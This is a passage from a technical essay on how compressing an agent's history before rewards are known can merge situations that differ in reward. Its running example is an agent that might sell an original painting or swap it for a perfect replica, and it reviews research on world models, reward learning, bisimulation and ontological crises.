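With a fitted reward of 0.95 per step, the model predicts 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5 for keeping the original. It predicts 9.8 for selling, the same 9.5 plus the 0.3 saved, so the agent sells. If the original was on the wall, keeping it was worth 10. Selling was worth 1.3, the 0.3 saved plus the reward of 1 for the current step, which began with the original still there. The agent lost 8.7 by selling, although the model predicted a gain of 0.3. It would have sold for any saving above zero, but selling is worthwhile only if the saving is more than 9.

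One might hope that labelled examples of sales would correct the model. They do change the fitted reward, but not the agent's choice.

| Labelled histories with the original on the wall | Fitted reward for "keep" | Remaining error | Predicted value of keeping | Predicted value of selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 5.3 |
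| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The model always scores selling 0.3 higher than refusing, because it uses the same reward for the steps after a sale as for the steps after a refusal. In the last row, the designer refits the model after every original has gone. All the new labels are 0 and the model fits them perfectly, but it still scores selling higher.

A labeller could prevent this sale by assigning the whole future loss to the act of selling, since the agent can see the dealer at that moment. But the labeller would have to do this for every action that might replace the original.

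### When the fault is visible

If the labellers know the full histories, they give contradictory labels for the same z. They label "keep" 1 after one history and 0 after another. The reward model can't fit both, so the designer sees a persistent error.

Contradictory labels can have another cause, though. People make mistakes, and some rewards are random. The remaining error splits into two parts:

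Var(R | z, a) = E[Var(R | h, a) | z, a] + Var(E[R | h, a] | z, a)

The first part is the variation among labels for the same history, which would exist even without compression. The second is the variation between merged histories, which is due entirely to compression.

To separate the two, the designer can fit another reward model to the same labels, this time using the raw histories. With 95% originals and accurate labels, the error is 0.0475 for the model on z and 0 for the model on histories. If the labellers' mistakes add a variance of 0.1, the errors are 0.1475 and 0.1. The gap is 0.0475 in both cases. (The reward part of the sufficiency violation in VIBES measures a similar gap in bits.)

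If labellers compare histories and always prefer one with the original to an otherwise identical one with the replica, a reward model trained on raw histories can learn to predict every choice, but a model trained on z gives both histories the same score, so it can't predict their choices better than chance.

The test works only if the labelled set contains histories that differ in provenance. If 1% of histories have a replica on the wall and the designer labels 100 at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 has a replica. Both models would then fit the labels perfectly by predicting 1 every time.

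A gap appears only if the data also include the same action after both histories. Suppose the training data come from a curator who always knows which picture is on the wall, exchanges a replica at once and otherwise keeps the picture. Every "keep" has a reward of 1, and every "exchange" has a reward of −0.2. A model on z fits these labels exactly, so there is no gap, even though the data include both h_N and h_S. An agent that plans with this model always keeps the picture. It expects a total of 10, but with a fair coin it gets 5 on average.

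Finally, the model on raw histories has to be able to detect the swap. If the swap happened thousands of steps ago and the network can't learn to use information from that far back, both models will have the same error, and the designer may blame noisy labels.

### When the fault is silent

Suppose the labellers judge scenes that a decoder reconstructs from z, and never see the real histories. The decoder receives the same z after h_N and h_S, so it shows the same picture on the wall, and a labeller who takes that picture for the original gives a label of 1 each time. The labels agree, and the reward model fits them without error.

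| What the labellers judge | Error of model on z | Error of model on histories | Reward predicted from z for keeping a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full histories, 95% with the original on the wall | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Full histories, all with the original on the wall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full histories in which an informed curator acts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scenes decoded from z | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Better sampling would fix the second and third rows. It can't fix the last row because the labels there depend only on z, so raw histories can't improve predictions of them. The fitted model then assigns a value of 10 to keeping and 10.3 to selling. For an agent with the original on the wall, the value for keeping is right, but the value for selling is 9 too high.

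In an earlier version of the painting case, the judge caused a similar problem by missing the swap. A better-informed judge would have solved it. Here, though, even a collector who cares a great deal about provenance can't express that preference, because the scenes don't show provenance.

If a clip is long enough to include the swap, a labeller may still remember it and label the later frames 0, so the labels contradict each other again. The fault goes unnoticed when the clip starts after the swap or when labellers judge each scene separately.

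### Labels for imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method of this second kind. It trains a generative model of the environment on behaviour recorded without rewards, then uses the model to produce new behaviour. A user labels each step of this behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral, and the labels are used to train a reward model. In the experiments, computer programs that applied the true reward function took the place of human users.

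The purpose is to let an agent learn that a place is dangerous without going there, by having the user label an imagined visit. In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Two methods that collected labels only on real behaviour learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues also point out that one generative model can support reward models for any number of later tasks.

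Their car-racing task most closely follows the order described above. An encoder compresses each image to 32 numbers, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, adds 256 more. Both learn without rewards. The reward model then takes these numbers as input. Training on the labels changes only the reward model, so reward gradients (the corrections that training derives from errors in predicted reward) never reach the encoder.

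The reward in this task depends partly on the past, because driving onto a new patch of road is good but driving over one the car has already visited is neutral. ReQueST earned more true reward than the two methods that used only real behaviour, so the compressed state was good enough for useful driving. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare its reward model with one trained on raw histories, so we can't tell from their results how reliably the memory recorded visited patches.

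ReQueST searches for informative examples among four kinds of imagined behaviour: behaviour on which several reward models disagree, behaviour with high predicted reward, behaviour with low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. None of these searches would find the missing distinction in the painting case. All the reward models receive the same z after both histories, and with enough labels their predictions converge. The predicted rewards for the two histories are also equal. Novelty is the distance between encoded states, which is zero here.

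Reddy and colleagues explain the search with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train so that it harms one person instead of several. Two moral theories may agree about every ordinary journey, so the method looks for an unusual case where they differ. A collector and someone who cares only about appearances also agree about most things, but they would value a perfect replica differently, and no decoded scene can show that an object is a replica.

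*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a simulated arena, where the task was to eat apples without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain red blocks. Rahtz and colleagues trained a model on recordings of this exploration to predict future images. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching videos generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how the reward should rise and fall.

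The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. In the version with the edge, training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and nearly all of those falls were the contractors' own mistakes. The reward curves trained only the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues sent reward gradients back through the image-predicting model, but only to choose actions that would make the videos more informative, not to change the model.

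The contractors based their curves on the distance to the nearest visible apple, so the best policy under those rewards alone would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues solved this with a hand-written rule that encourages the agent to eat the apple. The agent receives a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward falls from at least 0.7 to at most 0.1 within 15 steps, as it does when a nearby apple vanishes. The rule also makes the reward depend on the recent past. The reward model looks at one predicted image at a time, and a single image without an apple doesn't show whether the agent has just eaten one. The rule can add this information because the designers knew which event mattered and the event shows up within a few frames.

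The contractors saw little of the past because they judged clips of 50 frames, less than a second of play. That was enough to judge apples and edges, but a contractor who cared about a swap made a minute earlier could not have taken it into account. Rahtz and colleagues state the general assumption that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one. They warn that future AI systems might tamper with things in ways that people can't recognise.

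### How far current systems follow this order

Recent world models often freeze an encoder before any reward arrives, but what they freeze may compress single images and not whole histories. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They train it in stages:

1. A tokenizer, which compresses video frames, learns to reconstruct them and is then frozen.
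2. A dynamics model learns to predict the compressed frames that follow from the player's actions.
3. The dynamics model trains further, now also predicting rewards and the actions of human players.
4. The agent practises inside the finished model, which stays fixed while the agent's policy improves.

Reward gradients therefore reach the dynamics model in the third stage but never reach the tokenizer.

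This is less risky for provenance than freezing a summary of the whole history. A frame that shows someone swapping two pictures looks different from one that doesn't, so training a tokenizer to reconstruct frames encourages it to record the swap. The dynamics model can attend to the compressed frames in its context, and reward training could teach it to use the one that shows the swap. The tokenizer could still drop a detail too small to matter for reconstruction, and later reward training couldn't recover it.

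The model's context covers 9.6 seconds. Hafner and colleagues name short memory as one of its main weaknesses, along with mistakes about what the player is carrying. Training every part of the system on rewards would not lengthen the context.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without practicing in the game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds that way, though it did so in only 0.7% of hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. The rewards came from the game's record of events rather than from people judging decoded scenes, so if compression merged situations with different rewards, the merged state could receive contradictory labels. Hafner and colleagues did not test whether the model retains provenance.

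Their training data also show how a designer's choices affect the average. Half of the sequences used for reward learning are sampled uniformly, and the other half are chosen because they accomplish one of the tasks. If a designer sampled half of the histories uniformly in the painting case with a fair coin, and chose the other half because the original was on the wall, the original would appear in 75% of the data. The fitted reward for the merged histories would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the pictures had not changed.

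In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) start from a world model of the same design and try to add reward information afterward. They keep the tokenizer frozen and train new networks to rearrange its output into four groups, according to whether the content responds to the agent's actions and whether it is relevant to reward. A reward predictor receives only the two groups meant for reward-relevant content, and its errors train the new networks. They then freeze these networks and fine-tune the dynamics model, again with a reward loss.

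Here too, the reward gradients don't reach the tokenizer. They can make the information in its output easier to use, but they can't restore information it left out.

On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, and the original model averaged 0.175. Fine-tuning the original model for the same length of time without the four groups gave 0.167, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. On six altered versions of familiar tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 and the original model 0.246. CausalDreamer did better than the original when the background or an object changed, but worse on all three tasks with a new maze. Neither model did meaningfully better than random in four new environments. The differences vary by task, and Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

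Jha and colleagues also changed only the background of two tasks. In the rearranged representation, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell into the groups for irrelevant content, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the tokenizer's output. This shows that the method can separate out a visible difference that doesn't affect reward. Provenance, however, affects reward but is no longer visible, and they note that they did not test whether reward-relevant content stays in its own groups.

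Training everything at the same time doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) turn a pretrained model of images and text into a world model called DWELL. At each step, it computes a new latent state, z, from the previous one, the last action and the latest image, so z summarizes the history. The reward model learns alongside DWELL from the agent's continuing experience. But Li and colleagues write the reward loss as a function of the reward model's own parameters, which leaves open whether errors in predicted reward also change the summary.

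If reward errors can't change the summary φ, the reward model still fits averages over whatever histories φ merges, even though neither the world model nor the reward model was finished first. DWELL's average success rate over five environments was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the better of two methods that learned without a world model. This is evidence that the world model is useful, but it doesn't show which histories the model merges.

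Some systems have no reward model. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) trains an encoder to make future latent states predictable, with an extra term to prevent representation collapse. There are no rewards, so no reward gradient reaches the encoder. To plan, the agent encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final state is close to it. The model predicts the results of a whole sequence of actions at once instead of step by step. This raised average success on four tasks from 85.8% for the earlier LeWorldModel to 90.5%, and cut planning time from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds.

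As with JEPA-Bisim, a goal image can't specify the original rather than a perfect replica. There are also no reward labels that could contradict each other, so this kind of fault would show no sign from the start. The four tasks, which involve reaching places and moving objects, don't test for it.

### Frozen and trained encoders compared

The most direct evidence on freezing comes from experiments that swap the encoder and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider et al., 2024) did this with DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, and TD-MPC2, another agent that learns a world model. In some versions, the encoder learned from scratch with the agent. In others, a frozen network pre-trained on large image collections did most of the encoding, and only a single layer on top of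 it could adapt. Reward gradients reached that layer and the rest of the world model, but not the frozen network.

Across ten control tasks, the encoders trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as the frozen ones, and on average they did better when colours, shapes or objects changed. Schneider and colleagues also tried frozen encoders that had learned to reconstruct images from the tasks themselves. These did worse than encoders trained from scratch too, so the problem was probably not just that the frozen networks had learned from the wrong images.

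To find out why, they examined the world models on one task, swinging a pendulum upright. Models with frozen encoders predicted the next latent state about as well as the others but generally predicted rewards less accurately. Agents with larger reward prediction errors also tended to perform worse (r = −0.66, p = 0.004), while errors in predicting the next state correlated only weakly with performance (r = −0.22, p = 0.4).

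This pattern is what one would expect if encoders trained without reward had dropped something that rewards depend on, but it doesn't prove that they had. The pendulum's position is visible in the image, and the frozen networks may have encoded it in a form that is hard to use. Schneider and colleagues found that high-reward and low-reward situations were further apart and less mixed together in the latent states of agents trained from scratch than in those of agents with frozen encoders. One frozen encoder was an exception, with low reward errors but not good performance.

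Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pretrained networks. They used DINOv2 and CLIP as encoders in DreamerV3, and either froze them, fine-tuned the last quarter of their layers, or fine-tuned every layer. With either kind of fine-tuning, training the world model, which includes predicting rewards, could change the encoder. The tasks were picking up objects with a robot arm and driving on a simulated motorway.

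Jones and colleagues then tested the agents with changes that had never occurred during training, such as a new table surface, or fog and darkness on the road. Under the most severe changes, agents with pretrained encoders did much better than agents trained from scratch, and partial fine-tuning gave the best average performance. In normal driving conditions, the frozen CLIP encoder did clearly worse than all the others. Each result comes from three training runs.

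The two studies' findings are fairly compatible. Schneider and colleagues trained on 80% of the possible variations and tested on the rest, so their agents had already encountered similar changes in training. An encoder trained with the agent can learn what matters within that range. A pretrained encoder has been trained on many more kinds of image, which helps when the change is new, and partial fine-tuning adapts it to the reward while preserving most of what it learned in pretraining.

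Neither study can settle what happens to provenance, because both froze only the image encoder. DreamerV3's memory is a separate recurrent network, which was still learning from rewards in every version. In the painting case, even a frozen encoder could encode the swap when it happened, and training on rewards would then favor keeping it in memory. An experiment on provenance would have to freeze the memory as well, before any rewards arrive, and then compare reward models trained on its contents with those trained on the raw histories.

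## Can a representation be built for rewards that are not yet known?

Freezing a summary before the reward is known does no harm if the summary already separates every pair of histories that the reward will separate. A designer could therefore try to build a summary that works for a set of possible rewards.

### What a set of rewards requires

Bisimulation extends to a set of reward functions by requiring the reward condition, R(h, a) = R(h′, a), to hold for every R in the set. The transition condition stays the same.

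Partition refinement works as before, except that it starts with blocks whose members agree on every reward in the set. Histories that agree on two rewards also agree on any weighted sum of them, so a representation built for a few basic rewards also works for all their weighted sums.

Finding the coarsest grouping of histories for each reward separately and then combining the distinctions doesn't always produce a model that works for all the rewards. Suppose a closed crate contains a painting and a frame. After one history, both are originals or both are replicas, with equal probability. After another, exactly one is an original, and it is equally likely to be either. An owner who cares only about the painting has a 50% chance of an original in both cases, and so does an owner who cares only about the frame, so each reward alone allows the two histories to be merged. But opening the crate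 has four possible results, and their probabilities depend on the history, so a model that serves both owners has to keep the histories apart. The difference would also matter to an owner who wanted a matching set.

The number of blocks can grow quickly. Suppose a gallery has 20 pictures, and a separate coin toss decided whether each one is an original or a perfect replica. The agent saw the results at the start and can't exchange anything.

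| Rewards that might arrive | Blocks needed | Bits to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the first picture is an original | 2 | 1 |
| The number of originals | 21 | 4.4 |
| 1 if picture i is an original, for any i from 1 to 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

If k independent yes-or-no facts about provenance might matter, recording them all gives up to 2ᵏ blocks. Twenty such facts take only 20 bits to store, but they can give about a million blocks, and an agent that learns the rewards and transitions of each block separately would need experience of all of them. The designer also has to know which 20 facts to store.

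In the extreme case, the reward could be any function of the history. No two histories could then share a block, because some reward function gives 1 after one and 0 after the other. In the painting case, ten actions produce 2,048 possible histories (two possible first observations, then two choices at each step). The summary would have to separate them all, although a reward for having the original on the wall needs only two blocks. This is the problem behind Hutter's remark that only a one-to-one map is sure to keep every feature of interest.

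Any useful summary therefore rules out some rewards. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose which ones.

### Protecting labels

A designer can require an abstraction to preserve a fact without assigning that fact a reward. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, do this with labels attached to states. They want to check properties of a trained policy, such as whether it reaches its goal without first entering a failure state. This check depends on which states count as goals and failures, which the reward may not show. Their definition of bisimulation always includes the transition condition, and the designer can also require merged states to have the same rewards, the same labels, or both.

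In the painting case, the label "original on the wall" separates h_N and h_S even without a reward. The transition condition then adds any other facts that future values of the label depend on. Suppose a dealer might have taken the original away for good. When a replica is on the wall, the original may be in storage or gone. The label is the same in both cases, but an exchange brings the original back only if it is in storage, so the criterion separates these cases too. The designer therefore gets three blocks by naming only one fact.

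This grouping works for any later reward that depends only on the label and the action. For example, the same blocks work for a collector who wants the original on display and for one who prefers to hang the replica and keep the original safe.

Labels also avoid some of the problems with thresholds. In Delgrange and colleagues' label-based metric, two states are 1 apart if their labels differ. Otherwise, their distance is γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. The histories h_N and h_S are therefore 1 apart whatever the original is worth, while the reward-based metric put them only 0.4 apart when the original was worth 0.04 per step. Labelling the present fact is still safer than labelling a later event that depends on it. If the only label is "the owner has received a correct answer", the distance between the histories shrinks as the delay before the owner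 asks grows, just as it did for a delayed reward.

The guarantees assume that every state has the same label as the latent state that represents it, and Delgrange and colleagues show how to build this into their method. Someone still has to choose the labels and supply them correctly. For the painting, this requires a device or program that recorded the swap and has tracked every exchange since. If the designer labels the painting but not the frame, the summary can lose the frame's provenance.

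### Keeping the raw history

Another option is to keep the full record and decide what to merge once the reward is known. This builds on 1990s work on agents that add memory as they need it. In 1992, Chrisman proposed a method that splits an agent's internal states when doing so improves its predictions of observations. The method couldn't separate places that look the same but differ in reward, and Chrisman conjectured that splitting states by their usefulness would be impossible.

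McCallum, in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, showed that it was possible. The agent splits a state only if doing so helps it predict utility, so it remembers what the task requires and not everything it could perceive. McCallum, in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, describes the test in detail:

1. Take one of the agent's internal states and sort the visits to it by the state the agent came from.
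2. For each group of visits and each action, estimate the discounted future reward, with a confidence interval.
3. If the intervals for some action don't all overlap, make a copy of the state for each cluster of overlapping intervals.

In the painting case, the agent might begin with a single internal state for every view of the wall. If it always keeps the picture, visits right after it sees no swap lead to much more reward than visits right after it sees a swap. With enough data, the intervals separate and the state splits, which would never happen with a test based on predicting observations.

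This test looks back only one step at a time. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) introduced Utile Suffix Memory, which stores the agent's experiences in a tree. Deeper branches reach further into the past, and statistical tests determine which branches to keep, so the agent can remember a lot in some situations and little in others. By contrast, *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a fixed window of recent steps multiplies the number of states exponentially if it is too long and leaves different situations merged if it is too short.

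McCallum designed these methods to learn one task, but stored experience also helps when the reward changes. The designer can attach the new rewards to the old records and run the tests again. Rerunning the tests can reveal distinctions that did not matter under the old reward, because the records still contain them.

To act on the new reward, an agent needs its own history as well as the training data. Suppose the designer has kept every training record, but a deployed agent has kept only a summary that merges h_N and h_S. Retraining can teach the agent that originals matter and how to recover them, but the agent still won't know which picture is on its wall.

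Storing everything takes space, and searching it takes computation. McCallum argues that storage and computation will keep getting cheaper, while gathering new experience won't. The search can still be very hard, because the number of possible distinctions grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of time steps the search looks back.

A gradual search can fail in the painting case. Suppose the agent swapped the pictures at random on half of its steps, and the designer now labels each step by which picture was on the wall. The agent can't determine the picture from its last 5 actions, or even its last 50, unless it also knows what it saw at the start. Extending the history a little at a time would bring no improvement until it included the first observation, and the search might stop long before then.

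No search can recover what was never stored, such as a swap that took place while the camera was off.

### Predicting where every policy leads

Several methods try to do most of the computation for all rewards in advance. They rely on the successor measure, which gives the share of discounted future time that an agent following a given policy will spend on each state-action pair. An agent that knows these shares can evaluate the policy under any reward function by averaging the rewards of the pairs, weighted by their shares.

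Suppose the agent knows that the original is on the wall, exchanges the pictures once and then always keeps the replica. It spends 0.1 of its discounted time on "original, exchange" and 0.9 on "replica, keep". With the usual rewards, the average reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08. Dividing by 1 − γ gives a total of 0.8. If the owner wants the replica on the wall instead, the agent can reuse the same shares without relearning anything about the world. The average is then 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.88, and the total is 8.8.

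There are far too many policies to store a separate table for each, so forward-backward representations approximate the tables with two learned functions. The forward function F takes the current state, an action and a vector z that stands for a task. The backward function B takes a possible future state and action. Training makes the product F·B match the successor measure, divided by how common the future state and action are in the data. When a reward r arrives, the agent calculates

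z_r = average of B(s, a) r(s, a) over the data

and then chooses the action with the largest value of F(s, a, z_r)·z_r.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that such a representation can be exact only if it has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer dimensions, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values.

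If B has too few dimensions, the contributions to z_r cancel out for some reward that is not zero everywhere. The model then predicts that every action is worth 0, and multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. For example, if B gives the same vector to the original and the replica, and the two are equally common in the data, a reward of 1 for the original and −1 for the replica gives z_r = 0.

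The painting case has two states and two actions, so four dimensions would be enough to avoid this. A gallery of 20 pictures that the agent can exchange separately has 2²⁰ states and 21 actions, so an exact representation needs about 22 million dimensions. Practical systems use far fewer, so they perform badly on some rewards.

Training is also difficult because F and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues show that the method's update is not a contraction, so it isn't guaranteed to shrink the remaining error at each step. The argument from δ ≤ γδ in Hutter's theorem relied on that guarantee. Training may still converge, but the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply. In a test with only three states and three actions, the predicted successor measure ratios still had a noticeable error of 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

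Their simpler method, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data, and improves on that policy once when a reward arrives. In the three-state test, its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, although its target was different and easier. It scored higher than the original method on eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks, though some of the differences were very small. The average score rose from 246 to 645 with a simulated four-legged robot, but fell from 400 to 379 with a two-legged walker. The improved policy may not be optimal if a task requires several rounds of improvement.

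"All rewards" here means all functions of the state and action that the designer supplies. If the state is the camera image, the painting case has one state and two actions, so two dimensions are enough to represent every such reward exactly. A reward for having the original on the wall isn't one of them. If someone labels the data with it anyway, calculating z_r averages the labels for originals and replicas, causing the same errors as fitting a reward model late. The method can use provenance only if the state includes it.

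In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) distinguish two kinds of error caused by incomplete observations. Giving them to F causes errors in predicting what will happen, and giving them to B causes errors in identifying the task. They add memory to F, B and the policy. On simulated robots with noisy or missing observations, this worked better than the methods without memory.

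The memory processes windows of 32 steps, and the method learns to predict which windows will occur later. A window in which the swap is visible differs from one in which it isn't, so this training encourages the agent to represent the swap even without a reward. But once the swap has dropped out of the window, h_N and h_S lead to the same future windows again. Jeen and colleagues note that B can use a shorter history than F if the reward depends on less of the past than prediction does. Provenance, however, needs a long memory for reward even when a short one is enough for prediction.

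Training an agent to predict what people do can also preserve a distinction before any reward is known. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni et al., 2026) trains an agent on recordings without rewards to predict a representation of the future and imitate the recorded actions, then fine-tunes it on a new reward. If the recordings came from a curator who always exchanged a replica at once, the agent would have to notice the swap to predict the curator's first action. After that, the curator keeps the picture in every recording, so the agent no longer needs to remember what happened to imitate the curator.

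### Reusing a representation from an earlier reward

A designer may know some rewards already and expect later ones to resemble them. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, study when a summary learned for one task can help with another. They call a summary reward-predictive if it is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions:

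E[r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t] = g_t(φ(s), a₁, …, a_t)

One example is a grid of three rows and three columns, in which the agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. The row doesn't affect the reward, so three latent states, one for each column, are enough to predict every reward. A value-predictive summary, by contrast, only has to predict the value of a particular policy, so it may not remain useful when the best policy changes.

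(The equation alone is slightly weaker than bisimulation, because it would merge the early and late coin tosses discussed earlier. Lehnert and Littman's learning method also matches the transitions between latent states.)

The three-column summary would still work if the reward moved to the left-hand column, or if moving right began to fail half the time. It would be useless for a reward in the top row, because it merges the rows. Preparing for both kinds of reward would require keeping all nine squares separate. Lehnert and Littman state the general condition that a summary transfers only to tasks in which the merged states still behave alike. The rewards, the transitions and the best policy may all change. Their experiments show that, on such tasks, an agent with a reused summary can find the best policy from less data than an agent that learns about every state separately.

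Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, contrast this with earlier methods, most of which can transfer knowledge only if the transitions or the best policy stay the same. Both could differ between owners of paintings. A summary learned from a reward for the original would also serve an owner who values the original five times as much, one who wants the replica on the wall, or one whose storage room is often locked so that exchanges fail. It wouldn't necessarily record the frame's provenance. A summary learned from a reward for the picture's appearance would merge h_N and h_S, so it would not help any of these owners.

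The first summary also depends on the experience used to build it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a method that gives more weight to differences between states that the agent often visits. Like Deep Bisimulation for Control, this method can merge all of a task's states into one if the agent never receives a reward, which would leave nothing for a later task to reuse.

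### Keeping what the agent can control

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) list dependence on reward among bisimulation's limitations in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*. They trained Deep Bisimulation for Control in two versions of a two-dimensional maze, one where the reward depended on the distance to a goal and one where it depended only on the agent's horizontal position. With the second reward, the learned representation became much less sensitive to the agent's vertical position, so it would be a poor starting point for a later task in which vertical position mattered.

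This result is mostly what the criterion should produce. In an open room, exact bisimulation with the second reward would drop the vertical position completely. In a maze, bisimulation might have to keep some information about vertical position, because walls can make it affect horizontal movement.

The same experiments revealed a different problem, caused by the learning method. When the random numbers were correlated over time, the summary began to record them, although they affected neither the reward nor the agent's movement. The coarsest bisimulation would leave them out. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that the learned transition model started to predict the noise, which made the summaries of otherwise identical states differ.

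One proposal is to keep information about what the agent can control instead of what the reward depends on. The method trains an agent to maximise its empowerment, which is high in a state where the agent has many skills, meaning policies it can choose between, that lead to recognisably different results. A second network predicts which skill the agent used from its starting and final states. The forward representation keeps the information about the starting state needed for this prediction, and the backward representation keeps the information needed about the final state.

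In three simulated environments, the summary learned without rewards was at least about 1,000 times more sensitive to features relevant to control than to added noise. In the maze, a linear model could recover the agent's two coordinates from it. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that the backward representation separates all states that differ in features relevant to control if two conditions hold. The features must change deterministically, and for any two of their values, the agent must be able to reach both from some common starting point in a fixed number of steps. Under these conditions, the representation keeps enough information for any reward that depends only on those features.

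In the painting case, the agent controls which picture is on the wall, so this method might protect provenance, depending on what counts as the state.

Suppose the state includes the identity of the picture. If the agent starts with the original, "keep" leaves it with the original and "exchange" gives it the replica, so the final picture shows which action the agent took. The conditions of the theorem hold with one step, and the backward representation separates the two pictures, even if the only reward so far has been for appearance. Bisimulation would merge them in that case.

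The forward representation merges them, though. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that it treats two states as the same if they offer the same results through different actions. With the original on the wall, the agent gets the original by keeping the picture and the replica by exchanging it. With the replica on the wall, the two actions swap results. Merging such states is useful when two versions of a game differ only in which button makes the player jump. But an agent that had only the forward representation of the wall couldn't tell whether to keep the picture or exchange it.

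In the basic painting case, the agent receives only the view of the wall. Every skill ends in the same observation, so the second network can't do better than guessing, and empowerment is zero. The forward and backward representations both merge everything. The agent's actions still determine which picture is on the wall, but the training objective measures only effects that appear in the agent's observations.

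Using the full history as the state would give the agent something to observe, because the history records its actions. The backward representation could then track whether the agent has exchanged the pictures an odd or even number of times. But the agent couldn't control the initial swap, and the swap doesn't affect what the agent can add to its history. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that ignoring such features never reduces the maximum empowerment. A summary built from skills that ignore the swap could therefore omit it, and the count of exchanges doesn't identify the picture on the wall unless the agent knows which picture came first. Bastankhah and colleagues' proof that the representation itself drops irrelevant features doesn't quite cover this case, because it assumes that those features keep changing. They also leave partially observable settings to future work.

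A feature that the agent can't control may still affect what it should do. Suppose the agent can lock a room but can't change which picture is inside, and the owner wants the room locked only if the picture is the original. A summary of what the agent controls would include the lock but could omit which picture is in the room, even if the agent could see a sign identifying it.

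## Does the criterion solve the problem of carrying values into a new world model, or presuppose it?

Every method so far starts from one description of the world and determines how much of it to keep. But an agent may replace its world model with a better one that has different states. If the designer defined the agent's values in terms of the old states, someone or something has to restate those values in terms of the new ones.

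De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the problem of carrying values into a new world model an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. For example, suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model without atoms, it can no longer use that definition to determine which states are good.

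### Matching two models

De Blanc's models are POMDPs with a finite number of hidden states and no rewards. The agent keeps the same actions and observations when it changes models.

The method looks for a map f that gives, for each state x of the new model, a probability distribution over the states s of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is the average

U′(x) = Σ f(s | x) U(s)

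A second map, g, goes from the old states to the new ones. (De Blanc writes the maps as φ and φ⁻¹, although the second need not be the exact inverse of the first.)

A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with f, apply the action there, and translate the result back with g. This should give the same probabilities as the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations after translation.

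De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For true probabilities p and approximate probabilities q, this is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode events with a code designed for q when they actually follow p. It is zero if p and q are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that can happen. Let T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be their tables of observation probabilities. The method chooses f and g to minimise

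Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ g T₀ᵃ f) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ f) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ f T₁ᵃ g) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ g)

where each D adds up the divergences for all the states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which gives tables of the wrong size. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

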